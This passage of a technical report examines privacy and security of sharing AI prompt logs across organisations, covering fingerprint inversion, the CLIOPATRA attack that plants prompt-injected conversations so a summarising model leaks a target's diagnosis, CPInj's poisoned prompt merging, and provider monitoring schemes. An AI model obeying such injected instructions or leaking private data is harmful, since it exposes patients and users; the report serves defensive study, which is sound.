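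Rounding embeddings is another possible defence. Seputis and colleagues stored each number in 8 bits, which reduced BLEU from 63 to about 21 (out of 100) in one collection and left search quality almost unchanged. They used ready-made inversion models without retraining them on rounded embeddings. Retraining would probably undo much of the benefit, as it did with noise, because 8 bits still distinguish 256 levels and so preserve nearly all the information.

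Gill and colleagues did not test whether BinaryShield's fingerprints resist inversion, but the fingerprints discard far more information than Wang and colleagues' noisy embeddings. Cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and about 0 for unrelated ones, allows a rough comparison. The noisy embeddings had a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 to the originals. If an embedding's numbers follow a bell curve around zero, keeping only their signs lowers the similarity to about 0.80. Flipping 12% of the bits, as BinaryShield does at a privacy budget of 2 per bit, lowers it to about 0.61. An attack that succeeds against lightly noised embeddings therefore may not work on fingerprints.

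It doesn't show that fingerprints are safe either. With 12% of its bits flipped, a 768-bit fingerprint can still carry up to about 360 bits of information about the embedding, and a 3,072-bit fingerprint up to about 1,450. Claude Shannon estimated that English text contains roughly one bit per character, so even the shorter fingerprint could in principle hold a 70-character prompt. An actual attack might recover much less, but the noise alone does not make reconstruction impossible.

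An experiment could settle most of this with little computing power. A designer could train an inversion attack on fingerprints and publish the recovery rate for each noise level. Elaasar and Lopes trained such an attack on OpenAI's embeddings in about 62 hours on five graphics processors.

Such a test should include repeated fingerprints of the same prompt. If the bank fingerprints a prompt seven times with new random flips each time, a recipient can take a majority vote at each position and reduce the share of wrong bits from 12% to about 0.5%. The bank can prevent this by flipping the bits once and reusing the result. Redacting names from the prompt before fingerprinting it also helps, because an attacker then cannot recover them from the fingerprint.

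### What a model update reveals

In federated learning, participants send changes to a detector's parameters. In the simplest case such a change contains an embedding outright. Suppose the clinic makes one training step on one prompt, using logistic regression as Jayathilaka did. Let x be the prompt's embedding, y its label (1 for an attack, 0 for a benign prompt), p the detector's estimated probability of an attack and η the size of the training step. The changes are

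weights: η(y − p)x
constant term: η(y − p)

Anyone who receives both can divide one by the other to get x, then use an inversion model to rebuild the prompt.

When a step includes many prompts, the recipient sees only a weighted sum of their embeddings, which is much harder to separate. Each prompt's weight is the detector's error on it, y − p. If the detector already classifies most prompts correctly, the sum consists mainly of the few it got wrong. These would include innocent prompts that look like attacks, such as the nurse's message about halving a dose.

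Recovering text is more complicated when the detector is built on a larger language model. *TIGER* (2026) describes an attack on transformers, the networks behind most language models. It uses the gradients, the values used to adjust a model's parameters during training, and searches for words whose embeddings fit them. The attack can recover text one token at a time from models that read left to right, but it has to solve for all the tokens together in models that read in both directions, as many detectors do. Participants in federated averaging usually send the combined result of several training steps, which should make the search even harder.

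Secure aggregation hides the individual updates, so the server's operator would see only the sum for all 40 organisations. This protects them best when they all contribute similar amounts. If only the clinic's prompts caused errors in a given round, the sum would be nearly the same as the clinic's update.

Noise gives a firmer limit, but how much it obscures the signal depends on what it protects. The usual method caps the length of each update and then adds Gaussian noise to the total. To protect a whole organisation at epsilon 1, with a delta of one in a million, a detector with 768 parameters would need noise about 116 times as long as the cap. Even if all 40 updates pointed the same way, their total would be at most 40 times the cap, so after a single round the noise would be about three times as long as the strongest possible signal.

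Protecting single prompts requires much less noise relative to the signal. If every organisation contributes 1,000 prompts, their total can reach 40,000 times the limit for one prompt, while the noise stays at 116 times that limit. A shared detector could probably learn from that total, but a patient who appears in many prompts would have much weaker protection.

### How Clio summarises conversations

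Organisations could also share written summaries of what they see in their logs. The best-documented system of this kind is Anthropic's Clio, which works inside one company. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe these stages:

1. **Facet extraction.** A language model answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user wants done. Its instructions are to leave out private information.
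2. **Clustering.** The software computes embeddings of the answers and groups similar ones.
3. **Minimum size.** It discards clusters with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. **Description.** A language model reads a sample from each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short summary, again without private details.
5. **Privacy audit.** Another model rates each summary from 1 to 5 for privacy, and the software removes those that score 1 or 2.

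In a test on 5,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in Clio's final summaries. Clio also helped uncover a network of automated accounts producing search engine spam, although none of their conversations broke the rules individually. This is good evidence that comparing accounts can expose attacks that are undetectable from any single account.

However, the privacy test and the security findings come from different versions of Clio. For safety work, Anthropic leaves out the minimum cluster sizes and the privacy audit, and authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. Tamkin and colleagues also note that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

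### Extracting medical details from summaries

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, attacked a local copy of Clio. Their attacker wants to learn a particular person's disease, knows the person's age, gender and at least one symptom, and has a list of 47 possible diseases. The attacker can create accounts, send conversations and read the published summaries, but cannot see other people's conversations.

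The attacker plants conversations that resemble the target's, so that Clio puts them in the same cluster. The planted conversations contain a prompt injection that instructs the summarising model to name the disease. They also meet the minimum cluster size, because the attacker supplies all but one of the conversations needed. Exact reporting thresholds have the same weakness.

Annamalai and colleagues tested 100 invented medical conversations, mixing each one separately with 1,000 real conversations from WildChat. The attacker could search the summaries for known words or have a language model interpret them. A more cautious version of the attack answered only when a summary clearly matched the target. A language model that knew only the public facts guessed the right disease 22% of the time.

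| Models running Clio | Right disease, word search | Right disease, language model | Cautious attacker gave an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 71% | 81% | 65% |
| Gemma | 37% | 44% | 19% |
| LLaMA | 37% | 42% | 20% |
| Claude | 34% | 39% | 17% |

The cautious attacker's answers were right 98.4% of the time with Qwen and every time with the other models. This reliability makes the attack more serious than its modest gains over guessing suggest. Even with Claude, the attacker would learn the diagnosis of about one target in six and know that it was correct.

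Larger datasets offered more protection. With Claude and five known symptoms, the share of targets for whom the cautious attack worked fell from 26% among 1,000 conversations to 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. The last figure represents two people out of 100, so the true rate is uncertain. But the attack still worked on some targets, and a system that handles millions of conversations would have many possible targets.

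Annamalai and colleagues gave the privacy audit 163 summaries from which they had extracted a disease. It flagged none of them and gave more than half the top score. The auditing model treated age, gender and symptoms as generic facts, but together they can identify a patient to someone who already knows some of the patient's details.

Removing details at the start worked better. Claude's facet extraction kept the disease in 49% of the conversations, and an attacker cannot recover a detail from a summary if the extraction step has deleted it. Another test, with software developers' access keys, had a similar result. The attacker recovered 56 of 100 keys, and the extraction step had already dropped the other 44. The conversations in this test asked the assistant to reproduce the key unchanged, which probably made the key more likely to survive.

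### Anthropic's reply

Annamalai and colleagues reported the attack to Anthropic before publishing it. They say that Anthropic questioned how feasible the attack was but acknowledged the general risk, and that it was exploring better filtering and tighter access.

Anthropic has since opened Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, to more people. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups each received summaries of about 250,000 conversations. *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) reports a privacy audit in which testers from Imperial College London had two weeks to identify users from the published summaries and failed.

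That audit is reassuring about the risk from people who only read the summaries, but it didn't test an attacker who plants conversations. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult to justify the reward. It publishes a study's period and questions only afterwards, so an attacker would not know when to act or what to target. The planted conversations would also have to be picked in random sampling and get past automated and human review. Annamalai and colleagues respond that outside researchers, or people they know, may learn a study's design in advance, and that coordinated groups already send very large numbers of conversations.

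Sampling is probably Anthropic's strongest argument. If a study uses one conversation in a thousand, the target's conversation has a one in a thousand chance of being included, however many conversations the attacker plants. A scheme that looks for prompt injection can hardly use this protection. A sample of one in a thousand would have a 99.4% chance of missing all six copies of the questionnaire, so a security team needs to search everything. Such a scheme also collects injections on purpose, so hostile instructions will regularly reach any language model that summarises its logs.

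### The cost of a formal guarantee

*URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system similar to Clio but with differential privacy. The system adds noise when it clusters conversations and counts the members of each cluster. A language model then picks keywords for sampled conversations from a fixed list, and the system adds noise to the keyword counts. The model that writes the summaries receives only the most frequent keywords, not the conversations. The privacy guarantee holds regardless of what other conversations an attacker plants, but it applies to each conversation separately rather than to everything a user wrote.

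Urania's privacy guarantee greatly reduces the range of topics in its summaries. Liu and colleagues compared those topics with the ones from a simplified copy of Clio. Each total below is the sum of the privacy budgets of all the steps.

| Total epsilon | Share of topics preserved |
|---|---|
| No formal privacy | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

Even the strictest setting, an epsilon of 5, is fairly loose because it allows one conversation to make a result almost 150 times as likely. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the loosest private setting to 300 at the strictest.

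The remaining summaries were not obviously worse. A language model judge preferred Urania's in 62% to 70% of comparisons, although it scored both systems very low for quality. The main loss is in coverage. Liu and colleagues could not tell which topics disappeared, but noise affects small clusters most, and a new injection campaign would start as a small cluster.

Annamalai and colleagues also attacked a version of Urania that used a list of diseases as its keywords. At epsilon 25, the cautious attacker was right in 15% to 51% of answers, depending on the model, compared with 100% against Clio. At epsilon 50, the range was 58% to 100%. Both epsilon values are too large to guarantee much privacy, but the noise still helped because it sometimes put an unrelated disease in a summary, so the attacker could no longer trust the summaries.

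### False reports and fishing for prompts

A dishonest participant can also submit false reports. Suppose a competitor of the supplier joins the group of 40 and reports the supplier's genuine questionnaire as an attack. Organisations that block matches automatically would then reject real business documents. Sharing only a fingerprint makes this fraud easier because it hides the text that would show the report is false. A recipient can check the report only by opening the matching prompt from an innocent user.

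A participant could also use BinaryShield to search for private information in other participants' prompts. Recipients return the number of matches, so a participant could fingerprint a sentence about a rumoured merger, label it an attack and see whether anyone's users have written something similar. If false matches are as common as the rough estimate of 8,000 per 100,000 prompts suggests, they would obscure the results of such a search, as well as real attacks. Better matching would make both attack detection and searches for private information more effective.

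Secure aggregation and noise would limit fishing, because the sender would learn only an approximate total for the group. But each answer, including those about genuine attacks, would use some of the privacy budget.

### Poisoning a shared detector

Plain federated averaging lets a single participant greatly influence the result. If 39 organisations return a value of 1 for some parameter and one returns −39, the average is 0. An attacker could use this to make the detector ignore a certain kind of injection.

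Robust averaging, such as taking the median, reduces the influence of extreme values. The median of the same 40 values is still 1. Another option is to reject values outside a fixed range. If the range is −2 to 2, the dishonest participant can lower the average only to 0.925.

The median discards unusual but honest updates, so if the bank alone has seen a new kind of attack, the group may ignore what its detector learned. Computing the median also requires comparing individual updates, which secure aggregation is supposed to hide. A range limit fits better with secure aggregation because participants can prove that a hidden value lies within the range, as in Prio. Attested hardware could compute a median privately, if the participants trust it.

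### Shared text that carries instructions

Free text creates a further risk when another organisation's language model processes it. In *CPInj*, Liao, Zamanlooy and colleagues (2026) tested a system in which participants improve a prompt on their own data and send the new wording to a server. A language model there merges the versions, and the result goes back to everyone. In the main tests, one of the three participants submitted wording designed to cause subtle mistakes.

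The table shows how many medical research questions the models answered correctly. "Best detector" is the most successful of four existing tools for finding injections. APAgg, Liao and colleagues' own defence, checks the merged text against the original task.

| Model | No attack | Attack | Attack with best detector | Attack with APAgg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71% | 51% | 64% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 17% | 43% | 47% |
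| Qwen3-32B | 81% | 18% | 74% | 76% |

The detectors were unreliable. On a set of competition maths problems, one of them lowered Gemini's accuracy under attack to 27%, from 44% with no defence. The malicious wording still did some damage when only one participant in 15 was dishonest. Liao and colleagues did not test a group of 40.

These figures show that hostile text can survive rewriting by a language model and reach people who never dealt with its author. They do not predict what would happen in a threat feed, which does not normally merge its members' prompts. Written alerts, detection rules and cluster summaries could still carry instructions in the same way if recipients feed them to an AI assistant. Counts and bit strings cannot carry instructions, so limiting shared reports to fixed fields would remove most of this risk, but analysts would lose the explanations that help them understand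 an attack.

### Attackers who read the feed

The sender of the questionnaire might join the group to find out whether anyone has noticed it. On day 2 they would receive the bank's fingerprint. They could then fingerprint their own document with the same software, see that it matches, and reword it until it no longer does.

Query limits would not stop this, because the attacker needs no further contact with the group. A keyed code of the kind used in private set intersection would force the attacker to ask the key holder about every version, which would make query limits possible. But the code would protect only exact items, such as the web address, and the key holder would learn how often each honest organisation checks for attacks.

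Delaying reports would give the attacker less timely information, but in the questionnaire example, a week's delay would mean the bank's warning came after all six copies had arrived.

### What the defences cost

| Defence | What it limits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Checking who may join | Fake participants and attackers who want to read the feed | Small or new organisations may not get in |
| Limits on reports and queries | False reports in bulk, fishing | Honest members may reach the limit during a large campaign |
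| Reputation scores | Repeated false reports | Somebody must link each member's reports over time |
| Waiting for several reports | A single false report | Warnings come later, and one-off attacks stay hidden |
| Robust averaging | Extreme model updates | The group may discard rare but correct knowledge |

Reputation scores conflict most directly with privacy. To learn that the bank's reports are usually right, the operator must track which reports came from the bank, and that history shows how often attackers have targeted it. A pseudonym would hide the bank's name, but a run of reports about payment fraud might reveal what kind of business it is. A new member has no score, so others may ignore its warning even if it is the first to see an attack.

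For 40 organisations under contract, checking members' identities is probably the most useful of these measures. It makes fake accounts harder to create and lets the group hold someone responsible for false reports. It would not stop an attacker who has broken into a genuine member's systems, and it would exclude many of the deployments with the weakest monitoring, which would benefit most from other organisations' warnings.

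## How deployed systems keep, monitor and share logs

To run any of these schemes, the forty organisations would have to start with the logs they and their providers already keep. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each announced a system that searches for misuse in prompts that remain under the customer's control. Keeping logs with their owners is one part of federated logging. The other part, using an attack on one organisation to help others recognise attacks on them, is much less developed. Neither provider describes warning one customer about an attack on another, and the channels organisations use to warn each other were designed for web addresses and files, not prompts.

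### What providers keep by default

Anthropic normally deletes the prompts and responses that pass through its API within 30 days. It can keep text that its safety classifiers flag for much longer, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*:

| What Anthropic keeps | For how long |
|---|---|
| API prompts and responses | Up to 30 days |
| Prompts and responses flagged as breaking its usage policy | Up to 2 years |
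| Classifier scores for flagged chats | Up to 7 years |
| Data that customers send with feedback | 5 years |

OpenAI also removes API prompts and responses from its logs after 30 days, unless the law requires it to keep them.

Thirty days of logs would be enough to trace the supplier questionnaire, which reached all six organisations within eight days. That is short for an injection on a website, because many of those that Khodayari and colleagues found had been online for months. A provider that learned of one in June could search for requests that had included it since May, but not for those from March.

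Customers cannot always search the provider's copy of their logs. Anthropic offers a feed of activity records for customers' security tools, but on its developer platform the feed leaves out prompts and responses. OpenAI keeps enterprise customers' compliance logs for 30 days, so customers who want a longer history have to download the logs continuously.

The provider may not know which of a deployment's users sent a prompt. Anthropic lets customers attach an ID for each user, which helps it trace violations to one person. It asks customers to hash the ID first.

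### What zero data retention leaves out

Zero data retention removes the 30-day copy for customers whom the provider approves, but some traces remain. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers, and some optional features store data:

- Files that a customer uploads through the Files API stay until the customer deletes them.
- Prompt caching, which avoids processing the same text twice, temporarily stores some metadata and hashed representations of prompts.
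- Structured outputs, which make the model answer in a fixed format, store a description of that format for up to 24 hours, but not the prompt or the answer.

The agreement does not cover beta products, and may not cover data that a web search sends to other websites. If the bank's assistant had uploaded the hostile questionnaire through the Files API, Anthropic would still have the file after discarding the conversation about it.

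Even under zero data retention, OpenAI keeps images for manual review if its systems flag them as possible child sexual abuse material, according to *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). OpenAI also reserves the right to make a model ineligible for zero data retention for particular customers, after written notice. It would then keep their content in encrypted logs, which its staff could review only if the law required it.

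CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* advises buyers to ask whether "zero retention" covers metadata, telemetry and safety signals as well as text. Any of these that a provider keeps after deleting the text could have some detection value. For example, a provider that keeps only classifier results could notice a sudden rise in flags across many customers, but could not tell whether those customers had all received the same text.

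### Why the strongest models come with a 30-day log

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic stopped routinely offering zero data retention for its most capable models, sold as Fable and Mythos. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires 30 days of storage on every platform that offers them. The existing terms still apply to other models.

Anthropic's reason is that some attacks can be detected only by comparing several requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping that one works. Each version looks only a little odd on its own, so a system that deletes each request after checking it would miss the pattern that a month of stored requests can reveal.

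By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled process, for example after an automated system has flagged it, and a tamper-proof log records each access.

If a customer uses these models through Amazon Bedrock, AWS stores the data instead. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* states that AWS keeps all traffic to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 for up to 30 days, that AWS staff may review flagged traffic and that AWS does not share the stored data with the models' makers. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS keeps only the traffic that a classifier has flagged. This exposes far less private text but would miss the pattern that worries Anthropic, in which no single request looks suspicious enough to flag.

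Storing the data with cloud companies also splits the evidence between companies. If the questionnaire reached one customer that uses Claude directly and another that uses it through Bedrock, different companies would hold the two records, even though the same model processed both copies.

The rules have changed several times, so a company can easily lose track of its own settings. When Fable 5 first appeared on Bedrock, customers had to turn on the provider_data_share setting to use it. AWS withdrew the model after three days, and InfoQ (2026) advised teams that had turned on the setting for a whole account to restore the zero-retention default.

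### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards handles one request

Many customers in regulated industries could not accept the 30-day log. In September 2026, Anthropic announced an alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. It had designed EFS with more than 100 organisations, including a group that represents the security chiefs of the largest US banks. The public beta followed in November (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*).

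Suppose the bank in the questionnaire example uses EFS with storage in its own cloud account.

1. The bank's assistant sends the employee's question and the questionnaire to Claude, which replies. Safeguards check this request by itself, as they do under ordinary zero data retention.
2. The prompt and response go into the bank's cloud storage. The bank controls the encryption keys, the access rules and the audit log. After the transfer, neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy.
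3. Anthropic's automated systems read a rolling window of the stored traffic and look for patterns across requests.
4. If they find one, they create an alert called a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or responses. The bank can collect it from its storage or through an API and load it into its security information and event management (SIEM) system, the software in which security teams search logs and handle alerts.
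5. An analyst at the bank opens the conversations behind the alert and decides what to do. Staff at Anthropic and the cloud company cannot read them.

If the bank reaches Claude through Bedrock or Google's cloud, the cloud company runs the detection and the data stays in its environment.

Although the bank holds the keys, Anthropic's detector has to read the conversations to analyse them. Encryption protects the stored copy from outsiders and from Anthropic's employees, but the bank must trust that only the detector uses the access the bank grants. Anthropic's announcement does not mention attestation, which would let the bank check which program is reading its data. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali argues that attestation and similar techniques give stronger guarantees than policy alone. Tetali also lists software updates among the unsolved problems. An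 attested detector's hash would change with every update, so customers would need a way to approve each version without delaying urgent changes.

### What EFS looks for

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) monitors for serious misuse, which overlaps only partly with prompt injection. Anthropic lists attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and signs of stolen credentials. Stolen credentials are a good reason to monitor over time, because requests made with a stolen key can look ordinary individually, as Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

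The monitoring also covers agents that go beyond what their users intended, for example by exploiting a software flaw to get into an internal database. It might therefore catch an injection that makes an agent attack other systems, but it would probably miss the questionnaire's hidden line, which resembles an ordinary request. Each organisation also received only one copy of the questionnaire, so examining the bank's traffic over a longer period would reveal no repetition.

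Pogorelec notes that Anthropic does not disclose the length of the rolling window. An attacker who spaced requests further apart than the window would leave the detector with only part of the sequence.

Anthropic's announcement gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate. The customers quoted in it praise their control over storage and review, but none mentions an attack that the system caught. To support the general approach, Pogorelec cites an operation from Anthropic's September threat report, in which an AI agent targeted about 50 organisations and kept stolen credentials between sessions. That operation shows why monitoring across sessions could help, but not how well EFS does it.

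False alarms would mostly burden the customer, whose staff have to work through the alerts. Because a Safety Case contains no text, they may have to open private conversations to check an alert. This intrudes less than review by an outside company would, because the analyst works for the organisation that already holds the data.

### Customers who decline or do not qualify

Organisations have to apply for EFS, and Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* states that applying does not guarantee access. An organisation that does not qualify for EFS, or does not want it, can accept the 30-day log or use other models. On Anthropic's platform, a customer can turn on retention for one workspace and leave the rest unchanged. The clinic could, for instance, use Fable for administrative work and a less capable model for patient notes.

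Anthropic does not charge for EFS, but customers who store the data in their own cloud account pay for storage and for every read and write, including those the detector makes. They also need staff to handle alerts, which a large bank probably has already but the clinic may not.

Anthropic gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until EFS was ready for them. On Bedrock, AWS's terms end this period on 31 December 2026. During this period, the detector has no stored record of these customers' interactions to search, although Anthropic considers such a record necessary for catching the most sophisticated attacks. Presumably Anthropic judged the risk acceptable for a limited time and a vetted group.

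### OpenAI's version sends a signal to the provider

OpenAI previewed a similar system, Private Safety Processing, in August 2026. Customers can keep the content on infrastructure they control. OpenAI was also developing an option to store it on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with the customer's keys. The system differs from EFS mainly in who learns of an alert.

| | 30-day log for Fable and Mythos | EFS with customer storage | Private Safety Processing |
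|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text is | With Anthropic or the cloud provider | In the customer's cloud account | With the customer, or encrypted at OpenAI |
| Who can review flagged text | Approved reviewers at Anthropic, or AWS staff on Bedrock | The customer's staff | The customer's staff |
| Who receives the alert | The company that stores the text | The customer | The customer in full; OpenAI sees only category and severity |

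OpenAI can use the alert's category and severity to decide whether to act against an account. Its staff cannot read the conversation to check whether the alert was correct, so a customer who wants to appeal may have to show them the text. After a false alarm, a law firm might therefore have to choose between losing access to a model and disclosing a client's affairs. Under EFS, the customer's own staff handle the alert first. Anthropic did not say in its announcement whether it also keeps a record that an alert occurred.

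OpenAI gives no detection figures in its preview either. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports an example that OpenAI's head of product policy gave of a pattern across conversations, in which a person asks about weaknesses in a company's software and later asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Like Anthropic's examples, this concerns a user with bad intentions, not an honest user whose document contains a hostile line.

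### Whether anyone compares one customer with another

Anthropic writes that effective detection requires correlating data "across time and accounts". This could mean several accounts within one company or accounts at different companies. EFS's published design fits the first meaning better, because each customer keeps its text in its own storage and receives its own alerts. Anthropic's announcement does not describe comparing the bank's traffic with the insurer's.

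Pogorelec reports that Anthropic does not train models or classifiers on the monitored content, so an attack on the bank would not improve the detector that protects the insurer. Federated learning would use attacks on one customer to improve detection for the others.

EFS may therefore show the provider less than the 30-day log does. When Anthropic stores the text of many customers, it can in principle search all of it for one injection, much as its Clio system uncovered a spam network by grouping conversations from many accounts. The provider would need access to every customer's store to run the same search if customers kept their own text.

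The design could still support one if the bank chose to show Anthropic the hidden line. Anthropic could add the line to the detector, which already reads each customer's recent traffic, and alert each customer to its own matches. No organisation would see another's prompts. This would work like BinaryShield's broadcast of a fingerprint, except that the detector could compare full texts and so should recognise rewordings better. Customers would have to agree to searches for other companies' attacks, and the search would cover only customers of the same provider and only text within the rolling window.

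OpenAI is better placed to count alerts across customers because it receives a signal from each. Six alerts of the same category within eight days might suggest a campaign. But OpenAI describes the signal as a basis for enforcement, not for warning other organisations, and a category alone gives them nothing to search for.

### Gateways and companies' own security logs

Many organisations will rely on their own records instead, which often contain no prompts unless somebody decided to collect them. AWS leaves Bedrock logging off by default. Splunk, a maker of SIEM software, explains that customers have to enable it separately in each region, choose whether to record text and images, and select a destination. A company that runs its assistant in three regions but enables logging in one would miss the traffic in the other two, with no obvious sign of a gap. Logs sent to Amazon's S3 storage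 contain the complete record of each request, whatever its length.

Splunk's add-on for LLM gateways collects logs from two products, Bifrost and LiteLLM, and converts them to shared field names, so one search can cover both. Soto shows searches that display the full prompt and response next to a suspected injection. The add-on also labels retries, errors, unusually high token use and activity outside working hours, which a team can monitor without reading prompts or responses. Soto does not report how many attacks these searches find.

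A SIEM search that displays prompts helps an investigator but may expose a nurse's message about halving a dose to every analyst with access to the index. Storing content separately from metadata, as OpenTelemetry recommends, would let analysts search the metadata freely and request the content only when they had a reason.

A customer that uses EFS to store its Claude traffic in its own cloud account has a record of full prompts and responses. As a side effect, it may be able to search that record for an injection that another organisation has reported. The record would cover only the models and applications that use EFS, whereas a gateway can record traffic to several providers.

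### Filters that pool signals across customers

Some security companies claim to use an attack on one customer to protect another. SafePrompt, which checks prompts before they reach a model, documents this in unusual detail. Its *Network Intelligence* lists what the service keeps from each attack: its category, a fingerprint of its structure, a hash of the sender's network address, the time to the nearest hour and a confidence score. It states that the prompt itself never enters the shared data.

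SafePrompt's approach is central pooling rather than federated logging, because it has to read every customer's prompts to check them. Customers rely on SafePrompt to follow its own limits on what it keeps, as they rely on a provider to honour a zero-retention promise.

SafePrompt says that an attack on a financial app at 2 a.m. would be blocked at a healthcare chatbot by 3 a.m. Its description of the system suggests that this usually takes longer, because new patterns enter the shared library through a job that runs once a night, and only after they reach "statistical significance", which SafePrompt does not define. A faster process checks for sudden bursts of similar attacks, but it responds by making the filter more sensitive, without adding a rule for the new pattern. SafePrompt gives no figures for attacks caught or false alarms, so outsiders cannot judge how much the shared library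 improves detection.

SafePrompt's privacy claims also need more support. It says that prompts cannot be reconstructed from its fingerprints but reports no test of this. It promises to anonymise threat data within 24 hours, which suggests that some data could be linked to a customer before then. Unless its hashes of IP addresses use a secret key, anyone who holds them can recover the IPv4 addresses by trying all of the roughly 4.3 billion possibilities. SafePrompt changes the hash every day, which prevents long-term tracking but also means that an address loses its bad reputation within a day.

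Address reputation would also give the wrong result for the questionnaire. The request comes from the bank's own address, so the filter would mark the bank, which is the victim, as suspicious.

### What organisations exchange with each other

The forty organisations could use existing networks to send a warning. Banking, healthcare and other industries run information sharing and analysis centres, which are membership bodies that circulate written alerts and lists of indicators, such as hostile web addresses and hashes of malicious files. Many of these centres use STIX, a standard format for describing attacks, and MISP, an open-source platform for exchanging those descriptions.

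The bank could already send the questionnaire's web address through these channels. STIX has a type for web addresses, and recipients can load the entry into tools that block the address or search for it. STIX also has a "sighting", which lets an organisation report that it has seen a known item and how often. This is close to the count the bank wants from the other 39, but an ordinary sighting has no cryptography to hide who sent it.

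The hidden line is harder to send. STIX 2.1 has types for files and email messages but none for prompts, so the bank would have to define an extension or write the line in a note. MISP has a template for AI chat prompts, which gives members a place to put the text but does not help their software recognise a reworded copy.

PromptIntel, a public database created by the security researcher Thomas Roccia, publishes hostile prompts as "indicators of prompt compromise". Roccia also developed NOVA, a tool that describes such prompts with rules. A rule can combine keywords, similarity of meaning and evaluation by a language model, so it can match different wordings of a prompt. An organisation can run the public rules on its own logs without sending anything back, but attackers can read them too.

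Model developers share information separately through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025, the Forum announced an agreement between its members to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. The members exchange this information privately, so outsiders cannot tell how much of it concerns prompt injection. A bank or a clinic would benefit only if its model provider used a warning to improve the provider's own safeguards.

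There seem to be no public figures on how many prompt injections organisations have exchanged through any of these channels, or on how many attacks recipients stopped as a result.

### Why organisations share so little

The organisation that shares a warning usually gains least from it. Suppose the bank's analyst spends three hours removing private text from her report and answering questions, and the warning saves four other organisations ten hours each. The group saves 37 hours overall, but the bank loses three. The bank benefits only if the others warn it in turn, but each of them can save time by reading reports without writing any.

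A group can discourage this free riding by sending warnings only to contributing members. SafePrompt applies a similar rule to customers on its Business plan, who may stop contributing but then benefit only from what the network had learned before they left. Between organisations, such a rule would shut out the clinic, which has no text to search and little to report. It might also encourage members to send weak reports just to stay in the group. A small group may not need a rule, because six partners who know each other will notice if one never sends anything.

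A report can also harm the company that sends it. It shows that the bank's assistant read a hostile document and perhaps followed its instructions, which might alarm the bank's customers. It also shows when the bank knew. If a client lost data on day 5, the client's lawyers would want to know what the bank had done since day 2. The supplier named on the questionnaire could object to appearing in a warning, and may be innocent, since anyone can copy a company's logo. A lawyer who weighs these risks against a benefit to other companies will often advise the bank not to report.

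Competition affects what providers are willing to collect. In a risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic wrote that its 30-day log posed "real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)". OpenAI did not follow, and presented continued zero retention as an advantage for its customers. Within two weeks Anthropic had announced EFS. Customers gained more privacy, but providers now know that keeping more evidence for security may lose them business to rivals that keep less. Security vendors have a similar reason not to share attack data with competitors, because it is part of what they sell.

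Organisations that are willing to share still have no agreed way to describe a prompt for matching. A standard for fingerprints would have to specify exact versions of the embedding model, the redaction tool and the software that produces the bits, and include a plan for replacing them. If the forty organisations agreed on one embedding model and its maker later withdrew it, those with stored prompts could compute new fingerprints using a replacement, but a clinic that had kept only its old fingerprints could not compare them with the new ones.

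## Incidents in which prompt logs leaked or were kept against users' wishes

Providers promise zero data retention, customer-held storage and limits on staff access, but customers can rarely check whether they keep these promises. In 2026 a security company found a way to test some of these promises and caught intruders, resellers and an AI developer using material from prompts that should have stayed private. In 2025 a US court made OpenAI keep chats that it would otherwise have deleted.

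### How planted secrets reveal a leak

From July to November 2026, the industrial cybersecurity company Dragos sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each contained a canary token, a secret that existed nowhere else and served as bait. The tokens were AWS keys (credentials for Amazon's cloud), hostnames, web addresses and passwords (Cornelißen, 2026, in *Dragos*). Moore, Dragos's chief research officer, published the results on 19 November.

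With an AWS key, the test works as follows:

1. The researchers create a working key to an empty AWS account.
2. They put the key in a single request to one provider and note the time and the privacy settings.
3. They watch the account. Any attempt to use the key means that somebody has read the prompt or a copy of it.
4. They look up which request contained the key. The attempt itself also shows them a network address and what the person tried to do.

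A visit to a planted web address is weaker evidence of theft than a login with someone else's key, because an automated scanner may open links without anyone meaning harm, while such a login has fewer innocent explanations.

### Three breached providers

The bait exposed intrusions at three companies that run models for other businesses. The earliest began in mid-July, and none of the companies knew until Dragos told them, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026). Dragos's own summary, quoted in Schneier's *Privacy Violations in LLMs* (2026), makes a slightly weaker claim, referring to "activity indicating that data from at least three AI providers was exposed".

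The provider in the largest breach had received a couple of hundred AWS keys from Dragos during a few short windows in late October. The attacker got every request from those windows, including some that the provider had rejected before a model ran. This suggests that the attacker was copying traffic as it arrived, in which case the prompts would have leaked even if the provider had stored nothing.

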